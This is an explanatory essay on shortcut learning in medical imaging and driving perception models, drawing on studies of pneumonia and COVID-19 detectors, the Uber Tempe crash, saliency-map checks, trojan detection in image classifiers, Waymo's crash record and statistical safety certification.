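Many of the known failures of medical imaging models come from shortcuts, which are cues that work in the training data but fail elsewhere. One example is the style of label that a particular hospital puts in the corner of its X-rays.

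### A pneumonia detector and the hospitals it learned from

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a convolutional network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested it on new X-rays from both places and on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training images. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

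They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

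The network's score of 0.931 was misleading because the test set mixed images from Mount Sinai and NIH, so the network could score higher by recognising which hospital an image came from. Within either hospital alone, it did no better than the 0.815 it scored in Indiana, so the drop from 0.931 doesn't show that it failed to cope with a new hospital.

Suppose half of hospital A's 100 patients have pneumonia and none of hospital B's 100 patients do. A program that ignores the X-rays and ranks everyone from A above everyone from B will put each sick patient above 100 of the 150 healthy ones and level with the other 50. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (100 + 25)/150, or about 0.83. When Zech and colleagues ranked the patients in their mixed test set by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

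A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Like a probe's accuracy, this doesn't show that the pneumonia detector uses the information. An experiment that varied how useful the hospital was as a cue provides better evidence. Each training set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of the 20,000 had pneumonia. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the detector scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals but only 0.641 on images from Indiana.

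Explanation methods played a small part. Zech and colleagues made heatmaps for the network that identified hospitals, and some highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. But when they divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions on average. The cue was spread over most of the image, probably because of differences in scanning and image processing, so no heatmap could have traced it to one place.

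The researchers found another possible shortcut within Mount Sinai. A network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

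When set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network also wrongly flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia in Indiana, compared with 29% in the mixed test set. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The main fault was in how the researchers combined the data, and counting the pneumonia cases at each hospital would have alerted them to it before training began.

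### COVID-19 detectors that relied on labels and arrows

In 2020, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks learn. The usual training data was close to the worst possible choice, because any consistent difference between the sources of the images would separate those with COVID-19 from those without it. The 408 images with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while the 112,120 images without it came from the NIH.

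The networks did very well on new images from the sources they were trained on, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on the Spanish images instead, those networks also did much worse on the original images, even though the positive and negative Spanish images came from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks tested with stricter labels, which counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

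The researchers used several explanation methods to find the cause, starting with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the corners of the image and the markers that show left and right. The researchers also trained a pair of image generators, one to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones and the other to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, as they should, but often also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

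Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand, swapping the markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the markers on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. This is good evidence that the markers caused the change, which a saliency map can't establish by itself, but it comes from a single pair of images.

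According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers first saw performance fall on new data, which suggested shortcuts, and then used explanation methods to identify them. The second step is valuable because a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show its cause. For example, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report a COVID-19 model whose AUC was 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a longer period. They had to run four further sets of experiments to explore the discrepancy.

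DeGrave and colleagues go further and argue that hospitals should not deploy such models without explanations, because testing on data from other hospitals can miss a shortcut that also works there. They showed that networks can recognise the direction from which an X-ray was taken, even in images from hospitals they weren't trained on. If that direction is related to COVID-19 at both the training and test hospitals, a network could exploit it and still pass the test. This is a sound argument against relying on outside tests alone, but it is weaker support for requiring explanations, because it doesn't show that explanations would reliably find the shortcuts those tests miss.

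Another option is to inspect the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each check for one shortcut, such as a difference in sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection of X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. A dataset can pass these checks and still contain a shortcut that nobody built a detective for. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that analyses large collections and suggests images for a person to review.

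### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's logs. This timeline comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

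| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
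| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected the woman early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian, and its label for her kept changing. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal that depended on its label, but discarded the previous positions whenever the label changed. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane and that anything labelled "other" would stay still. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but after each label change the software treated her as an object that had just appeared.

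A correct label might not have prevented the crash either. The software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the street unless they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing only from their observed movement. The NTSB's crash report says the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then did not brake for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. By then a crash was unavoidable within the software's braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving.

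The car had enough time to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). Stopping from that speed takes roughly 42 metres, even within the software's limits on braking.

The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

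A better understanding of the perception model might have shown engineers why its labels were so unstable. But the rule for discarding previous positions was part of the software's design, and an engineer could have found it without explaining how any network worked. The hazard was also familiar, since Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. A test in which someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk could have exposed the problem. Uber's cars had already made about 50,000 trips on the same route, but these evidently had not led the company to fix it.

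After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions and to account for jaywalking. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The new version also classified her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The crash is weak evidence about convolutional networks in particular because, according to the log, the labels came from radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) rather than from the cameras.

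### Crashes under investigation in 2026

Investigators have published much less about the causes of most recent crashes. The best-established case concerns Ford's partial automation, which drives the car while a person supervises. NTSB (2026) lists several safety issues, including alcohol-impaired driving, limitations of the driver-monitoring system, deficiencies in how Ford implemented the automation, and the lack of federal requirements to record data. Of these four, only the deficiencies in Ford's implementation may concern how the car recognises objects, and then only in part.

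In one crash, a Ford in BlueCruise mode hit a stopped Honda that another driver had just changed lanes to avoid. While the investigation was still open, NTSB reported that data from the car showed BlueCruise was in use. That doesn't establish whether the software failed to detect the Honda, detected it but discarded the detection, or reacted too late.

AP reported in March 2026 that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, was examining nine Tesla crashes in fog and other poor conditions. The regulator is concerned that the cameras weren't picking out hazards and the software failed to alert drivers quickly. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature* (2026), the inquiry focuses on the system that should recognise poor visibility and warn the driver to take over. If that system is at fault, engineers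 could have understood exactly how the software recognises a clearly visible car and still missed the problem.

In September 2026, US authorities opened an inquiry into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The pattern suggests a problem with detecting stationary vehicles or responding to them, but opening an inquiry doesn't establish a cause. The code is open source, so outsiders can inspect it much more easily than most commercial driving software, but it was the crashes that prompted the inquiry.

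Two other fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes. This alone doesn't show that perception failed. A car might stop because its software detected an obstacle that wasn't there, because the driver didn't respond to a request to take over, or because of a mechanical fault. Logs could help distinguish these explanations, but studying the network's units without logs could not.

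### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

Researchers can measure how often inspection works by using controlled tests, where they already know the right answer. They can't measure this from real failures because nobody knows how many faults remain hidden.

The simplest saliency map shows how much the model's score S for a category would change with a small change in each pixel x_i:

$$M_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

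A saliency map should change when the model's weights change. For a model with two input pixels and a score of 3x₁ − 2x₂, the map is (3, −2), and replacing the weights with other numbers changes it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods do not meet this requirement.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used two tests. One replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through the layers. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, though it did no better than chance on new images. In both cases the network had no useful knowledge of how images relate to labels, so a saliency map that explained such knowledge should have changed substantially.

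The simple map above passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed because its maps barely changed even after the researchers randomised the weights. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using a trained model. A person who saw a neat outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird, when the outline came mainly from the photograph.

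Some other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, and their maps can mislead for a similar reason. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, and multiplying them by any gradient gives zero. The map therefore has the shape of the digit whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found that the signs of these maps changed when they randomised the network, but the maps still looked convincing.

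*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps (2021)* reports that the results of the first test depend on the images and the task. The researchers made pictures that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to label only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed on these pictures, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from those it produced for a random network. This weakens the case for rejecting the method altogether. A manufacturer also can't rely on a pass elsewhere and would need to repeat the test on its own model and images.

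### Faults that people don't know to look for

Passing a sanity check only shows that a map depends on the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added one cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to a single category of training images. They counted a network as faulty if it chose that category more than 85% of the time when they added the cue to other images, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and category.

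The researchers then compared saliency maps using a visual similarity score, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. The sound network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, even though that network ignored the tag. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound network was using it.

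The maps also helped little when the tag was missing from the image, because they can't highlight something that isn't there. Three of the four methods produced noticeably different maps for the faulty and sound networks on ordinary hand X-rays, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But an engineer who doesn't know about the fault has no sound network to compare with, and nothing in the maps would suggest a hospital tag. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

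Concept activation vectors measure how sensitive a network is to a concept that the user chooses. They revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and gave fewer false alarms than the maps. But they missed the blur, and could not reveal a cue that nobody had thought to test for.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been told about possible shortcuts and others had not. These are the median ratings for the faulty networks:

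| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 3 | 2 |

All three explanations made participants somewhat more cautious, but they clearly rejected the faulty network only when they both knew about possible shortcuts and had concept activation vectors. Some of the caution was indiscriminate, since participants who saw the most influential training images but had not been told about shortcuts gave the sound network a 3 as well.

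*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Both positions can be partly right, because explanations of faulty and sound networks may differ in ways that a program can measure but a person looking at one network would not notice.

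### Finding planted triggers

Another type of planted fault is a trojan, which makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training images. They used three types of trigger:

- a small patch, such as a smiley face that makes the network answer "bullfrog"
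- a visual style applied to the whole picture, such as a jaguar's coat
- an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork that makes the network answer "cicada"

The trojans reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by only 2.9 percentage points, so a routine test would have shown little sign of them. Yet most of the patches and styles worked more than 90% of the time, while the objects worked 31% to 43% of the time.

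The researchers first tested 16 saliency methods on an unusually easy task, highlighting a trigger patch in images that already contained it. Most did little or no better than an edge detector. The task would be harder in practice, because an engineer who doesn't know the trigger may have no images that contain it.

Feature synthesis methods, which include feature visualisation, don't need such images because they construct pictures that make the network give the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues showed the results of nine methods to groups of 100 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options. People using the best method were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, but they still missed about half the faults even though the right answer was always among the options.

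*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition in which one entry beat the earlier record. Entrants also tried to identify four secret triggers, all ordinary objects, without a list of options. Two of the five entries found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon.

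Angus Nicolson's entry found all four. It uses CLIP, an image-and-text model, to build concept activation vectors from words, so it can test thousands of concepts without collecting pictures of them. It measures how sensitive the faulty network's score for a given category is to each concept, does the same for an ordinary network, and ranks the concepts by the difference. If "carrot" raises the score for "drum" much more in the faulty network than in the ordinary one, a carrot is probably the trigger.

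This is the best result for inspection in any of these tests, because people found faults they didn't already know about. But they had two advantages that a car manufacturer would lack. They knew which wrong answer each secret trigger produced, and both entries that found all four triggers compared the faulty network with a sound one. A manufacturer could compare a new version of its model with the previous one, but this would not reveal a fault that both versions shared.

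People had at least some success finding every patch and object with one method or another, but no method reliably helped them find the styles.

### Which faults does inspection find?

Inspection works best when the cue is visible, confined to one part of the image, and recognisable to an expert as irrelevant. Zech and colleagues describe a plausible example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a tube. A network may learn to detect the tube and then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing at another hospital might not reveal this, because doctors there use tubes too. A saliency map that highlighted the tube would make a radiologist suspicious, and researchers could then confirm the problem by testing the network on untreated patients.

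Inspection is much less reliable for cues spread across the whole image, such as blur, sharpness, contrast or the traces left by a particular scanner. Researchers missed these even in controlled tests where they had planted the cue themselves. Such cues are common in medical images because every hospital has its own equipment and ways of processing images. Testing on data from other hospitals detects them better, provided the cues don't work the same way there.

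Neither method would have been enough to prevent the crash in Tempe, where the most serious faults were in the rules for using the perception system's output and in how Uber supervised its operators. Investigators needed the logs to reconstruct what had happened. Engineers normally find a fault in the logs only after something has gone wrong, but they can also examine logs after near misses, or after test drives in which the labels keep changing without causing a crash.

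These cases mostly test saliency maps and similar tools, not the kind of understanding that the Circuits group achieved for curve detectors. Someone who could explain a pneumonia detector in that much detail might well notice that it was using the hospital as a cue. Nobody had such an explanation of the pneumonia or COVID-19 networks, so their failures can't show whether one would have helped.

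## How can a perception model be shown safe without being understood?

Engineers can also test a perception model without knowing what any of its units detect, by putting it in a car and counting crashes as the car drives. But fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers, so counting enough of them takes an enormous amount of driving.

### How far does a car have to drive?

Suppose a car has a probability p of causing a death in each mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with a rate of p would have had only a 5% chance of achieving it:

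$$e^{-pn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and n is about 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles for a car as safe as human drivers. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is below its limit.

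Ladkin (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, that aerospace engineers reached similar conclusions decades earlier. Aviation allows about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours for its most critical functions. Showing by testing alone that a function meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously.

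The formula also assumes that p never changes. Retraining produces a new network with a new p, and miles driven with the old network are evidence about the new one only if the two behave alike, which someone has to show separately. A developer that updates its software every few weeks will never drive 275 million miles with one version. The value of p also depends on where and when the car drives, so a record from Phoenix in summer is weak evidence about Boston in January.

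An average can hide a serious weakness even when conditions don't change. If a car crashes 50 times as often per mile in fog as elsewhere, and fog makes up 0.5% of its miles, the fog raises its overall crash rate by only about a quarter.

### The record of driverless cars

Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, has published the most extensive record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

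| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58).

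Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used methods from its peer-reviewed papers and data that anyone can download. The analysis counts every crash regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

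The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, took another approach. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. This smaller reduction probably explains much of Waymo's weaker result for rear-end crashes in the table, since a car has limited control over the driver behind it.

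The IIHS study is more independent, although its mileage figures still come from Waymo, but it is less precise. With 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between roughly 60% and 75% because of chance alone, and errors in sorting the reports add further uncertainty. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

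Streetsblog USA also objects that human drivers are too low a bar, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo partly answers this with a study of insurance claims, which found 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than for people driving recent car models. But nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. Quartz (2026) reports another objection, that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped. This limits the conclusion to those roads, but it doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the human figures cover similar roads.

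In the same thread as Ladkin's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman argues that safety involves more than an average failure rate. A new technology might, for example, shift risk from one group of road users to another. The table is reassuring on that point because pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists all did better.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies to a Bloomberg article that considered the question open. It puts the reduction at roughly 80% to 90% on a wide range of measures. The reply is convincing for injuries on these streets, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are very close to the distance in the RAND calculation, but that figure requires a single unchanging system with no deaths, and it uses the death rate for all American roads. Waymo pools miles from many software versions,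 and it does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result.

The record also reflects a whole service, including several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, driving rules and remote staff who can assist the cars. It is good evidence that a car can rely on networks nobody can fully explain and still injure fewer people than human drivers do, but it doesn't show how safe another company's cars are. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common standard for measuring companies' safety claims, and most of Waymo's competitors don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

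### Limiting what depends on the model

Developers can reduce the harm from a perception model's mistakes without being able to explain them. The simplest way is to restrict the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Waymo's five cities get no appreciable snow, so its cars didn't have to handle snow before carrying passengers. A hospital could use a model only with the scanners, departments and types of patient it has tested the model on.

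A person or a system then has to notice when conditions fall outside the domain. This can be easy in a hospital, where software can read the scanner's model number from the image file. It is harder in a car, which has to recognise fog through the same sensors that the fog impairs.

Some developers add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A basic version flags an image when the network gives no label a high probability, but networks often give a high probability to some label even for images unlike anything in their training data. Other versions measure how far a layer's activations are from those for the training images. But a detector that uses only a late layer will miss differences that earlier layers have discarded, such as those between Feather and colleagues' metamers and the natural images they were made to match.

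False alarms are the other difficulty. A camera that takes 10 images per second produces 36,000 an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags one image in a thousand will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Developers can require several alarms in a row, but this slows the response, as Uber's one-second delay before braking did in Tempe.

An alarm is useful only if the system has something safer to do. A radiology program can leave the image to a radiologist. A driverless car can slow down, pull over or ask a remote operator for help, though stopping in a live traffic lane creates a new hazard. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

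### When do backups fail together?

Adding a second sensor could make missed pedestrians much rarer. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million.

But some scenes are harder than others. Suppose all the misses occur in the hardest 1% of scenes, where each system misses one pedestrian in 10. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall. In the hard scenes, one pedestrian in 100 is missed by both systems, which makes one in 10,000 overall. That is 100 times the rate given by multiplying their overall miss rates, even though neither system influences the other.

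A backup network needs different training data or a different sensor, because networks trained on the same photographs tend to fail on the same images. Separately written programs have a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people separately write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million tests. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have by chance, partly because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts.

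Using different kinds of sensors helps because a condition that impairs one may not impair another. Darkness impairs a camera much more than a lidar, which supplies its own light. But heavy rain and fog can impair both, and sensors may also fail together if they share a power supply, a clock or the software that combines their signals. Adding a sensor would not have corrected the rule that discarded the woman's previous positions in Tempe.

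Developers can check whether two systems fail independently by comparing how often both miss the same object with the product of their individual miss rates. This works best on deliberately difficult scenes, because ordinary driving produces too few misses for a useful comparison.

### What can a mathematical proof establish?

Formal verification proves that a network behaves as required for every input in a defined set, whereas testing checks only some of the possible inputs. For example, the 3×3 edge filter described earlier gave an image patch a score of 65. If every pixel can rise or fall by up to 2, the score can change by at most 2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 2 × 8 = 16, so it stays between 49 and 81. If the next layer counts anything above 40 as an edge, this proves that it will report an edge for all of the nearly two million versions of the patch with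 whole-number pixel values, without our having to test any of them.

A deep network is harder to verify because of its ReLUs. If a ReLU could be either on or off for the inputs being checked, an exact proof may have to cover both cases, and 300 such ReLUs give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good algorithms rule out most combinations without examining them, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

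In the classic success, Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of the networks in ACAS Xu, an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has about 300 units. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) puts the practical limit at a few thousand units. That limit is too low for tools that calculate bounds, as in the edge example, instead of examining every case. The annual contest for verification tools has included networks as large as VGG-16, though only for very small changes to single images.

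The main obstacle to verifying vision networks is arguably specifying what they should do, rather than their scale. The ACAS Xu networks take in five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can write down what the network should do when that aircraft is far away and slow, but nobody can write down which grids of pixels show a pedestrian. Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove a much narrower property: that the network's label for one photograph won't change if no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. This rules out small adversarial changes to that photograph, but it doesn't prove that the label is right, or anything about other photographs.

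### A certificate from samples

Levy and Perl propose a statistical alternative that needs no access to a network's weights. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. The developer or an independent body then tests whether the model meets the limit. This separates the measurement from the decision about how much risk to accept, which belongs to the public.

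The measurement starts with an image that the network classifies correctly. Software makes many randomly disturbed copies of the image and, for each copy, records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, or do so after a standard transformation, the software uses that distribution to calculate how often confidence in a wrong answer would cross a chosen threshold. It then averages the results over many images and adds a margin of error.

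Assuming a bell curve lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample, but this assumption is also its weakest point. A one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples can show that the middle of a distribution looks normal, but they contain almost no information about values that far from the average. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold when the values aren't normal. They also cite a comparison with exact calculations on ACAS Xu networks, where the estimates were off by less than 1%. That comparison supports the method for failure rates of a few per cent, but it hardly tests an estimate of one in a billion.

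The margin of error is a problem too. Levy and Perl suggest calculating it with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1. To keep the error below t with a confidence of 1 − α, the number of images has to be

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

The proposal's example is an automatic brake with a failure limit of 10⁻⁹ and 99% confidence. Setting t to 10⁻⁹ requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years to process at a billion images per second. A limit of one in 1,000 requires about 2.3 million images, which is practical. The proposal therefore looks useful for moderate failure rates, but it can't show that a system meets the aviation-style limit in its own example.

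The units also differ, since the limit in the example is per hour and the method measures failures per disturbed image. Because the method starts only from images the network gets right, it doesn't count a pedestrian the network misses in a clear photograph. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs. Their brake is a worked illustration, and they name a trial on a real system as a next step.

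The proposal would require a new certificate after every material update or change in operating conditions. Because the test is automatic, repeating it would be much easier than driving another 275 million miles.

### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

None of these methods is enough alone, so safety engineers combine them in an assurance case, which Waymo calls a safety case. Its top claim might be that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe on a given route. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and state the assumptions that connect them.

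Levy and Perl's idea of a risk budget shows how the parts can fit together. The failure rate in each condition, multiplied by the share of time spent in that condition, gives its contribution to the total. With made-up numbers for the shuttle:

| Condition | Share of hours | Dangerous failures per billion hours in that condition | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94% | 100 | 94 |
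| Rain | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Fog | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 1,144 per billion hours, of which fog contributes 1,000. If the operator excludes fog from the design domain, and a monitor recognises 99% of the foggy hours and stops the shuttle, fog's contribution falls to 10 and the total to 154. The safety case then needs evidence that the 99% is right and that a stopped shuttle isn't itself a danger. A reviewer can challenge each of these claims separately.

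Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether each new software version is ready, and later checks that process against the crash record. The order matters because the National Academies want evidence of safety before broad use, not investigations after accidents. They also recommend advance review of planned deployments, similar to the ethics boards that approve experiments on people. The RAND arithmetic means that driving can't supply all the proof in advance. Gradual expansion helps, and Waymo drove about 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. But even 74,000 miles without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one in 25,000 miles, so at that stage the rest of the safety case has to justify the risk.

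*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* suggests that interpretability has a modest role in the case for a model's safety. For this study, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in explanation methods and certification, all from or living in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. Some thought explanations would have little influence on certification. Others, especially those who had used them successfully, thought they should contribute one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Several had found errors in models by using explanations. Almost all doubted that anyone could truly measure how explainable a model is. The researchers recruited the experts through their own professional networks, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to how common each opinion is.

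Two of the experts raised a problem with using explanations as evidence. Certifiers normally assume that a manufacturer's evidence is correct and check only whether it meets the requirements. But a saliency map can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive, so certifiers would have to examine how the manufacturer produced it, and few have the expertise.

Another expert pointed out that conventional testing also makes an assumption, that one test case can represent a whole class of similar cases. A program that handles a payment of £50 correctly will probably handle £51 correctly too. Adversarial examples show that this assumption can fail badly for a network.

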